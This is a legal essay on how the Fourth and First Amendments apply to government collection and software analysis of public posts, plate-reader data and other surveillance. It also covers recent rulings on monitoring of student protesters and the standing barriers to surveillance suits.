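In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform and followed the car carrying it from Minnesota to Wisconsin. They lost sight of the car, but the beeper led them to a cabin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anyone could have seen where the car went. The defendant had warned that such a ruling would allow round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen. Justice William Rehnquist replied that if "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" ever occurred, the Court could decide then whether different principles applied.

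In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), an earlier stage of the *Jones* case, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that police had conducted a search by tracking Antoine Jones's car for four weeks. Anyone could have seen Jones on a particular trip, but Judge Douglas Ginsburg thought the chance that a stranger would see all his trips in a month was "essentially nil", so Jones had not exposed his movements as a whole to the public. Those movements also revealed more together than they did separately. An observer learns little about a woman from one visit to a gynecologist, Ginsburg wrote, but learns more if she goes to a baby supply store a few weeks later.

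The word "mosaic" came from national security cases in which the government argued that documents should stay secret because an enemy could combine harmless-looking facts into something damaging.

The Supreme Court ruled for Jones in 2012 on the narrower ground that police had physically attached a device to his car. Five justices went further in two separate opinions. Alito, writing for four of them, accepted short-term tracking on public streets but thought long-term tracking violated people's expectations of privacy in most investigations. He did not say when tracking became a search, only that it had become one before the end of the four weeks that police tracked Jones. Sotomayor thought even short-term GPS tracking could reveal too much.

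### The argument in five steps

The theory depends on three premises, from which the last two steps follow:

1. The government conducts a search when it violates an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.
2. People reasonably expect others to see some of what they do in public, but they do not expect anyone to record and combine all of it.
3. The combined record reveals facts, such as an illness or a religion, that the separate observations do not.
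4. An agency that compiles the record therefore learns what people reasonably expected to keep private.
5. The agency has therefore conducted a search, even if none of the observations was a search by itself.

The third premise is true of many people's posts, since language models can often work out someone's politics from comments about other subjects. The second premise is the weak one. Nobody would have followed Jones for a month by chance, but a stranger who opens a public profile can scroll through years of posts, in order and with dates. Reading 1,000 posts at ten seconds each takes less than three hours.

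The premise is more convincing when no single page displays the whole record. A person may have accounts on several platforms under different names and comments on hundreds of other people's pages. A stranger would have to link those accounts and comments before seeing it all.

The theory also concerns how much a record reveals about one person, and adding 999,999 other people to the database doesn't make that record much more revealing. An objection to the number of people an agency monitors therefore has to rest on something closer to the concern about dragnets in *Knotts*.

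### Aircraft, cameras and plate readers

The cases closest to monitoring public posts are about cameras that record people in public. *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) is the most favorable of these to the mosaic theory. In 2020, Baltimore's police hired a company to fly planes that photographed about 90% of the city, once a second, for up to 12 hours a day. Each person appeared only as a dot, but analysts could follow a dot to and from a crime scene and compare its path with footage from street cameras.

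The full Fourth Circuit held, 8–7, that using this data was a search. The tracks had gaps because the planes did not fly at night, but Chief Judge Roger Gregory wrote that analysts could often reconnect them and identify the person from habits such as starting and ending the day at home. The same reasoning could help people who post under pseudonyms, since the court did not treat a record as harmless merely because it contained no names.

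Three weeks later, in *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), the Seventh Circuit allowed surveillance that lasted much longer. Federal agents investigating a drug ring had aimed three cameras at Travis Tuggle's home for about 18 months. The court was uneasy about this but held that it was not a search. The cameras showed who came and went at one address but not where Tuggle went when he left. In *United States v. Moore-Bush* (2022), agents had watched a Massachusetts home for eight months through a camera on a utility pole. The First Circuit's six judges split evenly on whether that was a search. All six agreed to admit the evidence, because the three who considered it a search thought the agents had acted in good faith.

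Automated license plate readers are harder to classify. Each one records cars at a fixed spot, but a large network can trace a car across a city. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), Massachusetts' highest court held that using four cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod to track a suspected drug dealer's crossings was not a search, because they revealed little about the rest of his life. Justice Gaziano added that tracking someone with enough cameras in enough places would be a search.

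Norfolk, Virginia, has more than 170 license plate cameras from Flock Safety, the leading supplier. Two drivers sued the city, and their lawyers say the cameras recorded one of them 526 times in about four months. Judge Mark Davis let the suit proceed in 2025, but after both sides presented evidence, he ruled for the city in *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026). He treated the case as a test of the dragnet question from *Knotts* and noted that courts had almost uniformly found no search when police queried plate databases. According to the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the city won because its cameras do not capture all of people's movements.

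The drivers appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the court that had ruled against Baltimore. EPIC (2026) supports them, arguing that police can combine plate records with other data to infer private facts. The Institute for Justice (2026), which brought the suit, still listed the case as active in August. Davis ruled five months before *Chatrie*, so the appeals court will have to consider a precedent he did not have.

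*Chatrie* has already divided trial judges. In *United States v. Kyle*, a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, looked up a car in Flock's database only because it had California plates. He gave "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, but he had not seen a violation, according to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026). The database returned a month of records that included more than 50 sightings in several states. In October 2026, Judge Sara Hill relied on *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* to hold that the query was a search.

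In November, Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, called her reasoning unpersuasive (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). He relied on the older rule that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads. According to Reason, challenges to plate readers have nearly always failed, but Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, thinks recent cases indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional.

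The facts in some earlier cases did little to help the defendants. *N.D.Ohio*, a post on a Fourth Amendment blog, quotes a ruling that counts the license plate sightings in previous cases. Several involved only a handful, although a query in one returned 2,500 results. The Ohio judge admitted the evidence before him but called the plate data in his case a "qualitative leap forward" and warned police that they might lose such evidence if they did not get a warrant.

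| Case | What police used | What it recorded | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Maynard* (2010) | GPS tracker | One car's trips for four weeks | Yes |
| *McCarthy* (2020) | Four plate readers | One car's crossings of two bridges | No |
| Baltimore (2021) | Planes with cameras | Most of the city in daylight | Yes |
| *Tuggle* (2021) | Three fixed cameras | One home for about 18 months | No |
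| *Moore-Bush* (2022) | One pole camera | One home for eight months | Judges split 3–3 |
| Norfolk (2026) | More than 170 plate readers | Cars passing fixed points | No; on appeal |
| *Kyle* (2026) | Multistate plate database | More than 50 sightings in a month | Yes |

The length of the surveillance explains little about who wins, since Tuggle lost after 18 months and Jones won after four weeks. People have mostly won when the technology followed them from place to place and lost when it watched particular places. *Kyle* suggests that watching enough places can amount to following someone, but Davis rejected that conclusion for Norfolk, where there may have been more sightings.

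Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* defends plate readers on the grounds that they make separate observations on public roads, only where there are cameras, and cannot show what happens in private spaces. Public posts are also separate observations, and they exist only where the author chose to write something, but they can reveal what happens inside a home.

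Drivers have a stronger argument than people who post online that they did not choose to expose their information. Coin Center's *Flock Is Different* points out that people can turn off location tracking or stop using a service, but the law requires drivers to display a license plate. The government does not make anyone post in public, apart from cases like the visa applicants who must make their accounts public.

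### Kerr's objections and the replies

Kerr set out the main objections in a 2012 article, *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*. Courts had traditionally asked whether each step of police conduct, taken alone, was a search. Under the mosaic theory, they judge a series of steps together, so they must first decide which steps belong in the series. For online posts, a court would have to decide whether to count the same person's Reddit and X accounts together, and whether to add posts that another agency collected.

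The court would also need a time limit. If an analyst reads someone's posts for a week, stops for six months and then reads for another week, the two weeks might count as one period of surveillance or two.

Another problem is how to treat what police did before they crossed the line. Suppose reading 500 posts is lawful and reading 501 is a search. Either the first 500 readings become unlawful in retrospect, or the agency keeps all but the last post. An officer would struggle to follow such a rule, especially without knowing what other officers had already read.

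In an October 2026 lecture, published as Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* (2026), Kerr argued that the only coherent choices for courts are to treat the use of plate readers on public roads as always a search or never a search. He said most people probably want something in between, but a rule based on the number of cameras would encourage towns to stay just under the limit. A rule against combining data would be hard to apply, partly because connecting pieces of information used to be considered good police work.

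Brazeal, in *Mass Seizure and Mass Search* (2020), replies that judges already add acts together when they decide whether police have seized a person. A brief stop, which requires reasonable suspicion, can turn into an arrest, which requires the higher standard of probable cause. Brazeal would similarly require probable cause for the most intrusive digital surveillance and only reasonable suspicion for less intrusive kinds.

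Courts also choose somewhat arbitrary numbers when they need them. The Supreme Court generally gives police 48 hours to bring a person arrested without a warrant before a judge, and it limited its holding in *Carpenter* to seven days or more of records. Justice Alito also wrote in *Jones* that police who are unsure whether they need a warrant can always apply for one.

These replies are fairly persuasive when police are following one suspect, but less so for a monitoring program. An agency can't resolve its doubts by getting a warrant for a million people, because it has no evidence against most of them. Brazeal's lower standard does not solve this either, since the agency lacks even reasonable suspicion.

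Brazeal therefore proposes that courts sometimes judge a mass surveillance program as a whole and weigh its benefits against its intrusions. The model is a 2004 case in which the Supreme Court allowed police to stop every driver briefly at a checkpoint. Under this approach, a court could ask how many real threats a program had found, a figure agencies don't seem to publish. But Brazeal's examples are web browsing histories, phone records and app location data, all more private than public posts.

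Ferguson (2024) proposes asking whether the government is rummaging through personal data, rather than counting observations, and applies this test to long-term pole cameras. Collecting everyone's posts to see what turns up sounds like rummaging. But a court might answer that the historical complaint about rummaging concerned officials who searched homes and private papers, and that looking at something on public display is not rummaging.

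### Whether *Chatrie* makes the theory unnecessary

Kagan's criticism of a grace period in *Chatrie* resembles Kerr's criticism of the mosaic theory. Her solution is to protect phone location records from the first minute. This makes the theory unnecessary for those records, because courts don't have to add them up to find a search.

That solution is not available for public posts, because reading one is not a search. The U.S. Supreme Court majority also distinguished *Knotts* partly because officers there had followed a car only on public roads, where it was "in plain view". A government lawyer could quote that passage in a case about posts.

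A reading more favorable to people who post starts from Kagan's panopticon argument and judges the database as a whole instead of counting. A court could ask whether an agency can use its database to reconstruct people's lives and, if so, treat every query as a search.

However, the court would still need to decide how complete a database must be. That is difficult with cameras and harder with posts, which vary much more in what they reveal. *Chatrie* probably weakens the mosaic theory for public information, because it lets judges protect private records without the theory and gives them several reasons to distrust it elsewhere.

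### Whether analysis is itself a search

An agency that lawfully collects a million people's posts must still analyze them to learn much. Under the traditional view, that analysis needs no separate justification. Lipman (2018), in *Protecting Privacy with Fourth Amendment Use Restrictions*, explains that courts have generally not treated what police do with information after collecting it as a search. Under this view, an officer can study a lawfully taken photograph for a week without conducting a new search.

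Kerr (2026), in *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, offers a version of this view for databases. He argues that whether a scan is a search, and how large a one, should depend on what it exposes to human observation, not on how much raw data it filters. Suppose software checks a billion private messages for a particular bomb threat and shows an analyst three of them. The analyst learns what those three contain and that the others did not match. Kerr would count what the output implies, but he would not treat the scan as if someone had read a billion messages. He also applies this approach to AI queries.

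A related argument relies on the Supreme Court's holding that a drug-sniffing dog's sniff of luggage in an airport is not a search, because it reveals only whether the bag contains illegal drugs. Software that revealed only crimes might be treated the same way. A political score would not, because it reveals a lawful opinion. The argument would also be hard to apply to threat detection if, as in the million-account example, more than 99% of the alerts were about harmless people.

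Berman (2017) departs from the traditional view in *When Database Queries Are Fourth Amendment Searches*, arguing that some queries should be treated as searches because what the government does with data can threaten privacy as much as collecting it. She would require advance review, a reason for the query and a defined scope. These requirements would build on the practice of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees certain national security surveillance and has at times restricted how agencies query their databases.

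*Extraction, Retention and Use* (2025) makes a similar argument about border agents, who searched travelers' electronic devices 30,200 times in 2017. It argues that agents who keep data from a device should need suspicion to use it later. In a 2016 piece on aerial surveillance of Baltimore, the Cato Institute used the term "pre-search" for recording everything and looking through it afterwards. It argued that reversing the usual order should not remove constitutional protection. That point fits the collection of posts well, though Cato's example was activity in and around homes.

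Berman's view has some support in the courts. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the Second Circuit considered emails that the government had intercepted while targeting foreigners abroad. It held that searching the stored emails for information about a person in the United States was a separate event that had to be reasonable in itself. A trial judge later ruled that the FBI had needed a warrant for some of those searches, but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception.

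That precedent would be hard to extend to public posts. The emails were private, and the government could collect them without a warrant only because it was targeting foreigners. Queries about an American let agents use that power to read messages that would otherwise have required a warrant. An agency that queries public posts is not avoiding a warrant requirement.

Courts are divided on whether opening a file flagged by automated matching is a search. Technology companies detect child sexual abuse images by computing a short code, called a hash, for each uploaded file and comparing it with the codes of known images. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), a detective opened files that a company's software had matched. The Fifth Circuit held that this was not a search, because he only confirmed what the match had already indicated. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held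 that an agent conducted a search when he opened four matched images that no Google employee had looked at. The agent learned what the images showed, whereas he had known from the match only that they were the same as images someone had labeled before.

*Wilson* gives some support to the view that a search depends on human observation. But in an earlier case, *United States v. Crist* (2008), a federal trial court in Pennsylvania held that government agents' computing hashes for every file on a man's computer was itself a search. All three cases were about private files, so none establishes that running software over public material is a search.

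A test based on human observation has a gap if software can act without anyone looking. If an agency let a score place travelers on a list for extra questioning, the score would affect them before any official had read it. Kerr's test could perhaps cover this by treating the list as exposed to the officers who use it.

Berman's view has the opposite problem, because it could cover too much. Police search their own files by name every day. A court would have to separate those ordinary queries from intrusive ones, and explain why inferring someone's religion from their posts is a search when police use a model but not when a detective reads the same posts.

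### The million accounts under both questions

In the million-account example, the agency first collects 1,000 public posts from each person. A court would probably not call that a search, because any stranger could read one person's posts in an evening. The posts would also usually reveal few of the person's movements. If software could work out the author's location from one post in 20, 1,000 posts would yield 50 locations over several years, about as many as the deputy in *Kyle* got for a single month.

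The Baltimore ruling gives people who post publicly some support for objecting to the breadth of the collection, since the planes recorded practically everyone who went outdoors. But people in Baltimore could avoid the planes only by staying indoors, while people who posted online could have kept their posts private.

The agency then analyzes the posts, and its software flags 10,089 accounts. Under Kerr's approach, a court would consider what the list exposes to the staff. It shows a score for each flagged person and implies that the other 989,911 people scored lower. The posts behind the scores are public, so the court would probably find no search. If the agency instead ranked everyone by inferred political party, the list would expose a guess about each of a million people. Berman's approach could require a reason for that query, and the agency would have none for most of those people,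 but courts have not yet gone that far with public information.

A court would therefore most likely decide the case on the first question, holding that collecting public posts is not a search and that the agency may analyze what it lawfully holds. A judge who wanted to set a limit would have the most precedent for treating a reconstructed list of one person's whereabouts as a search, especially if software had assembled it from accounts the person kept separate. The political ranking might trouble people more, but an objection to it has less support in Fourth Amendment cases.

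## When watching speech violates the First Amendment

An agency that ranks a million people by inferred political party could violate the First Amendment even if it breaks no Fourth Amendment rule. Fourth Amendment cases usually depend on how the government got its information and whether the person had kept it private. In First Amendment cases, courts care more about why officials took an interest in someone's speech and what they did next. People who publish a post can therefore still make any free speech argument, even though they have given up most privacy arguments.

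The First Amendment does not protect posts that commit fraud, incite imminent violence or make true threats. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that to convict someone of making a threat, the government must show that they at least consciously disregarded the risk that others would see their words as threatening violence. The First Amendment does protect opinions, even those most people find repugnant.

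### What an author would have to prove

The government discriminates by viewpoint when it treats people worse because of the side they take. A ban on insulting ICE does this because it applies only to ICE's critics, whereas a ban on posting officers' home addresses applies to critics and supporters alike. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to speech restrictions based on viewpoint, so the government must prove that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it rarely does. But software that labels a post "anti-ICE" doesn't stop the author from posting again, so a court may require some penalty or burden before applying that test.

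A retaliation claim requires such a burden. The speaker must show that the speech was protected, that officials acted in a way that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that they would not have done so but for the speech. An arrest clearly meets the second requirement, and an investigation sometimes does. In *White v. Lee* (2000), the Ninth Circuit ruled for three Berkeley residents who had opposed a housing project for homeless people. Federal housing officials had investigated them for more than eight months, demanding documents and threatening subpoenas. Secret monitoring is harder to challenge on this ground because it deters people only once they learn of or suspect it. Software could also make the cause harder to prove. If a score combines hundreds of features, even the agency may not know whether someone's opinions pushed them over the threshold.

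Officials also may not use threats to get someone else to punish a speaker. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's top financial regulator had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials cross the line when a reasonable person would understand their conduct as a threat meant to punish or suppress speech. An agency that found a hostile post and threatened the author's employer or platform could therefore violate the First Amendment.

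Surveillance can also be challenged for burdening freedom of association. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court barred Alabama from forcing the civil rights group to hand over its members' names, because members identified in the past had lost jobs and faced violence. In 2021, the Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state. It objected to a "dragnet" that covered tens of thousands of charities each year, although the information mattered in only a few cases. Mass analysis of posts resembles that dragnet, and software could compile a rough membership list from public follows, tags and photographs. However, both states had compelled disclosure, which an agency does not do when it reads public posts.

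The right to speak anonymously mainly protects people from having to identify themselves. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, under which a woman who opposed a school tax had been fined. If an agency demands an author's name from a platform, the platform or the author may be able to object before a judge. They may not get that chance if the agency instead uses a language model to work out the name from the author's posts.

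The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit came closest to ruling on surveillance itself in *Hassan v. City of New York* (2015). Muslims in New Jersey alleged that after the September 11 attacks, New York police had photographed mosques, recorded worshippers' license plates and sent informants into Muslim groups, choosing whom to watch by religion. Although anyone on the street could have seen some of what the police recorded, the court let the plaintiffs proceed with claims under the First Amendment's religion clauses and the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection guarantee. It held that intentional discrimination did not become lawful merely because the police wanted to prevent terrorism rather than to harm Muslims. The city settled in 2018, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

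*Hassan* would probably apply to a program that flagged people for posting about Ramadan. It would help less against a program that flagged Democrats or Republicans, because courts don't give political groups the same special protection under the equal protection guarantee. Members of those parties would have to rely mainly on the speech and association claims.

### The trial over foreign students

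In *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* (2025), a case about foreign students and academics, officials' reading of protesters' public posts and articles led to arrests. After a nine-day trial, Judge William Young held that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same free speech rights as citizens. He found by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases normally require, that the secretaries of state and homeland security had acted together "intentionally to chill" those rights.

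In a later case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (2026), the parties accepted Young's findings and agreed on many details of the evidence. ICE's intelligence office reviewed roughly 5,000 protesters, including U.S. citizens, and at least 75% of the leads came from Canary Mission. The office borrowed analysts from its counterterrorism and cyber units to get through the list, and software could have reduced that need for staff. Between 10 and 50 of the team's roughly 200 reports led to referrals to the State Department.

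Peter Hatch, who ran the intelligence office, told his team to look for any statements supporting Hamas, but nobody gave him a definition of "supporting terrorist organizations". John Armstrong, a senior State Department official, testified that, in his opinion, calling for limits on military aid to Israel could lead to immigration consequences. He also said the department had no policy of revoking visas over protected speech.

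The case of Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, shows how little speech could lead to arrest. ICE's report on her included an op-ed she had co-written in a student newspaper, which criticized the university's response to calls to divest from Israeli companies. A State Department official recommended revoking her visa even though he wrote that ICE had provided no evidence that she had made antisemitic statements or expressed support for terrorism. Officers arrested her outside her home in March 2025, and she spent more than six weeks in detention before a court ordered her release.

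Young found no written policy of deporting people for their ideology. He concluded instead that officials had made examples of a few people to frighten others into silence. He described the review as "essentially frictionless", because officials approved action against nearly everyone whose name reached them. The parties in the later case, however, agreed that 25% to 30% of referrals about temporary visa holders did not lead to revocation or removal.

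Armstrong testified that if officials got such decisions wrong, the result could be another September 11 or Boston bombing. Young acknowledged the officials' responsibility but objected to using lawful political speech as a reason for punishment.

When Young set the policy aside in January 2026, he also protected noncitizen members of the two academic associations in the case. If the government changes a covered member's immigration status, a court will presume the change was retaliatory, and the government must prove otherwise. An appeals court could still reverse him on the law, or reject his factual findings if they are clearly erroneous. No appeals court had rejected the findings by August 2026, when the California court relied on them.

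### A student newspaper's challenge to the statutes

Young ruled on how officials had behaved. The publisher of *The Stanford Daily* and a former student using the name Jane Doe challenged the statutes that officials had relied on. One lets the secretary of state revoke a visa at any time, at his discretion. The other lets him make noncitizens deportable for lawful statements if he personally determines that their presence would compromise a compelling foreign policy interest.

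The government first argued that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. It said it had finished reviewing its 5,000 leads and that fewer than 1% had resulted in a visa revocation. In an earlier order in *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (January 2026), Judge Noël Wise found that figure uninformative because the government had not said how many of the 5,000 were noncitizens or critics of Israel. The government had also not promised to leave future protesters alone. Doe had deleted a social media account, and the newspaper's foreign writers had withdrawn articles. Wise held that people who censor themselves out of a well-founded fear of punishment have suffered an injury.

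In August 2026, Wise declared both provisions unconstitutional as applied to protected speech. The government had conceded that they discriminated by viewpoint and content when officials used them this way. It argued that she should compare the statutes' lawful uses with their unlawful ones, but she applied strict scrutiny. The deportation provision failed because it placed no limit on which speech could justify deportation and restricted only who could decide. The government also had narrower tools, such as its power to deport people for terrorist activity or espionage.

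The government said it wanted to counter support for terrorism. It cited a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups "material support", including some speech. Wise replied that the ban covered speech coordinated with such a group, but that people could still advocate for the group independently. That distinction matters for software because a classifier may label a post "pro-Hamas" without any evidence that its author had contact with Hamas.

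She also held that the provisions were too vague for people to know what they could safely say. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said that no one would lose a visa for complaining about paper straws. At trial, the government suggested that someone might lose one for commenting on a peace deal under negotiation abroad.

The plaintiffs got a declaration but no injunction. Under federal law, only the Supreme Court can block the deportation provision outright. Wise could have ordered the government not to revoke the plaintiffs' visas over their speech, but officials might then have needed to know who the anonymous plaintiffs were. She decided that the declaration made such an order unnecessary for now. Her decision also doesn't stop officials from reading posts or compiling files on student protesters, as long as they do not use protected speech to revoke visas or deport people.

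### Jobs as a clue to opinions

Officials can also infer a viewpoint from someone's work. In May 2025, the State Department announced visa restrictions for foreigners it considered complicit in censoring Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), the department later sent a cable instructing officers to search the LinkedIn profiles and work histories of H-1B visa applicants. Officers who found that an applicant had worked in areas such as fact-checking or content moderation were to pursue a finding of ineligibility.

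The department said it was defending Americans' free speech from foreign pressure. In July 2026, Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that it probably burdened speech and association based on viewpoint. Some of the coalition's noncitizen members had narrowed their research or stopped speaking publicly, and its American members had lost collaborators.

LinkedIn pages are about as public as online information gets, and searching them for job titles is easy to automate. Boasberg's ruling suggests that a neutral-looking search term does not make a program constitutional if officials chose it to find people on one side of a debate. The ruling is preliminary, however, and the search was tied to visa denials.

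### From a public post to a name

Anyone can read a post under a pseudonym, but the author's name may be available only from the platform. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has brought a federal class action on behalf of four anonymous critics of ICE to challenge the government's efforts to get such names, according to *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (Michael Kunzelman, Associated Press, 2026). One of the four wrote "Burn ICE to the ground" in a Bluesky post about an ICE-related shooting. Another, a college student, directed an expletive at DHS, ICE and Trump on X.

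The ACLU says that over the past year DHS sent technology companies hundreds of administrative subpoenas, which an agency issues itself. It claims that when users and companies resisted, the government turned to grand juries, which are more secretive. A grand jury decides whether to bring criminal charges and can demand evidence. According to the ACLU, government lawyers have issued dozens of grand jury subpoenas to platforms and plan to pass the personal information they obtain to ICE investigators.

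The government must respond by December 14, 2026. Boasberg, who is also presiding over this case, will hear arguments on January 6. Prosecutors reportedly call the investigation "Investigation 18", but its scope is still unknown. Officials did not respond to requests for comment.

The ACLU has good reason to call the investigation a "bad-faith fishing expedition". In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court required reporters to testify before grand juries but said that a bad-faith investigation would raise different issues. In 2017, the Ninth Circuit applied that standard when prosecutors investigating a government contractor wanted the names of people who had reviewed it anonymously on Glassdoor, an employer-review website. The court found no bad faith and required Glassdoor to provide the names.

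The posts alone may not settle the question. "Burn ICE to the ground" could be a figure of speech for abolishing the agency. In 1969, the Supreme Court treated a much more personal remark about getting President Lyndon Johnson in a rifle's sights as political hyperbole. But prosecutors may investigate before they know whether a crime has occurred, and someone who means to burn down an ICE building might use the same words. Investigating the college student's expletive is harder to justify, unless the government knows something about the student that is not public. A pattern of subpoenas over insults would be much better evidence of bad faith than one subpoena over an ambiguous post.

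### What the government can say in reply

The government's simplest defense is that officials may read public posts because anyone may. This defense is strong against a complaint about reading alone, but much weaker once officials act on what they read, because an ordinary reader cannot revoke a visa or issue a subpoena. *Hassan* also suggests that officials cannot lawfully choose whom to watch based on religion, even when anyone could watch the same people.

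Another argument for allowing monitoring is that investigators need no suspicion before they look. The Supreme Court has said that a grand jury may investigate just to make sure nobody is breaking the law. In a 1978 case about journalists' phone records, Judge Malcolm Wilkey argued that the First Amendment adds nothing to the Fourth and Fifth Amendments' limits on good-faith criminal investigations. The Ninth Circuit took a middle position in *United States v. Mayer* (2007), where an FBI agent had joined a group that advocated sex between men and boys. It required the investigation to have a legitimate law enforcement purpose that outweighed any harm to First Amendment interests, and held that this one did. Under that approach, an agency could monitor posts without suspecting each author, but curiosity about its critics would not be a sufficient reason.

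The government's best precedents are about immigration. In 1972, the Supreme Court let officials deny entry to a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak, and it refused to weigh the professors' First Amendment interests against the official reason for keeping him out. In 1999, it held that people in the country unlawfully generally cannot fight deportation by arguing that the government singled them out for their politics, though it said there might be exceptions in outrageous cases.

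Wise answered the first of these by distinguishing people seeking entry from people already here lawfully. The distinction is well established, but it leaves applicants abroad with much weaker claims. The 1999 decision could be more troublesome for students. If officials can end someone's lawful status by revoking a visa, they may argue that the person can no longer challenge selective enforcement. Young and Wise addressed that risk by also ruling against speech-based revocations, but higher courts may give the government more latitude.

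### Software that ignores opinions

To avoid these problems, the agency with a million accounts could tell its software to look for threats of violence from any political side, against anyone, and to ignore the author's religion and party. That program would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, while one that ranked everyone by inferred politics would be more vulnerable.

| Claim | Neutral search for threats | Ranking by inferred politics |
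|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint discrimination | Weak, if officials apply the same standard to every side | Strong if officials treat the groups differently; uncertain if they only keep the list |
| Retaliation | Weak, unless officials punish protected speech | Weak until officials use the list against someone |
| Coercive threats | Weak, unless officials pressure an author or a company | The same |
| Association | Weak, because the agency compels no disclosure | Somewhat stronger if the list identifies members of groups |
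| Anonymity | Weak, unless the agency demands names | The same |
| Religious targeting | Weak without intentional discrimination | Strong if officials use religion to decide whom to rank or watch |

A search limited to threats against ICE has neutral instructions and a legitimate purpose, but it will mostly turn up ICE's critics. That alone probably doesn't make the search unlawful, just as police guarding an abortion clinic may look mainly at abortion opponents. Counting "negative references to ICE", as ICE's request to contractors proposed, is harder to defend because a negative reference is an opinion and can be made without any threat.

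Biased errors are also difficult to challenge. Even if software wrongly flags people who write in African American English three times as often as others, courts generally require proof that officials intended to discriminate, and an agency that did not know about the error did not intend it. Its position would be weaker if it learned of the problem and kept using the software, though knowledge does not automatically prove intent.

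Honest mistakes may be the largest gap in First Amendment protection. If agents visited the owner of every flagged account in the million-account example, thousands of people who had said nothing unlawful might post less. Each could show that their speech was protected and perhaps that the visit was intimidating. But if the agents sincerely believed they were checking a threat, it would be hard to prove that they were retaliating against an opinion.

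## Who can sue over being watched

Some people learn that officials have read their posts when agents question them about one, but most people covered by a monitoring program never find out. A federal court won't hear a lawsuit merely because the program might be unconstitutional. The people suing must first show standing, meaning a concrete injury that the government caused and a court can remedy. To get a court to stop the program, they must also show that the injury is continuing or likely to happen again. Courts dismiss many surveillance suits for lack of standing, before considering whether the surveillance was lawful.

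### The Army's files on protesters

The oldest obstacle to suing is *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), which also involved mostly public information. After troops helped put down the 1967 Detroit riots, Army intelligence began collecting information about civilians who might cause unrest. Agents attended public meetings and clipped newspapers, and the Army stored some of what they gathered on computers. Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, exposed the program in a 1970 magazine article, and a group of activists sued.

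The Supreme Court ruled against them, five to four. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a "subjective 'chill'" could not replace "specific present objective harm" or a threat of specific future harm. The Court had let people challenge other policies that discouraged speech only indirectly. In those cases, though, the government had regulated, forbidden or compelled something, while the Army had only watched people and kept files.

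The activists' lawyer had also conceded that the Army had not frightened his clients, who were suing partly on behalf of less courageous people. Later plaintiffs face the same difficulty, because people bold enough to sue the government are usually still speaking, and those who have stopped speaking may not want their names on a complaint.

Plaintiffs have done better when they could point to a harm other than fear. In 1989, the Ninth Circuit let several churches sue over immigration agents' secret recordings of their services because worshippers had stopped coming. In *Hassan*, the Third Circuit held that being singled out for surveillance because of religion was an injury in itself.

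An agency that only collects and scores a million people's public posts is doing much the same thing the Army did in *Laird*, on a larger scale. Under that decision, a person who posts less because of general unease about the program probably can't sue.

### Proving that the government watched you

*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) made it harder to sue over secret surveillance. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. They spoke regularly to people abroad who seemed likely targets, and some had begun flying overseas to avoid using the phone.

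The Supreme Court held, five to four, that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs' claimed injury depended on a series of guesses. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, use this law to do it, get a court's approval and succeed in intercepting a conversation, and the plaintiffs would have to be part of that conversation. Justice Alito added that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance they only feared. By the same logic, if a person deletes an account as a precaution, a court may consider the harm self-inflicted.

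A few months later, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked an order requiring a Verizon company to hand over its customers' phone records. The ACLU, a customer, sued, and the government argued that the ACLU lacked standing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. Clapper*. In *ACLU v. Clapper*, decided in December 2013, Judge William Pauley found that the group had standing because the government had undoubtedly collected its records, but he dismissed the case on other grounds. In 2015, an appeals court agreed about standing and held that Congress had not authorized the phone records program.

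People who post publicly might find it fairly easy to prove that the government collected their posts, since an agency may openly say that it gathers everything on a platform. That proof would help them less than it helped the ACLU, whose case involved phone records. Those records are not public, whereas copying a page that anyone may read is not obviously an injury. These plaintiffs therefore need to show what the government has done, or is likely to do, with the posts.

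A false label may not give a person the right to sue either. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau's software compared people's names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and wrongly marked 8,185 of them as possible matches. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports the company had sent to businesses could sue for damages. The labels on the other 6,332 had stayed in the company's files.

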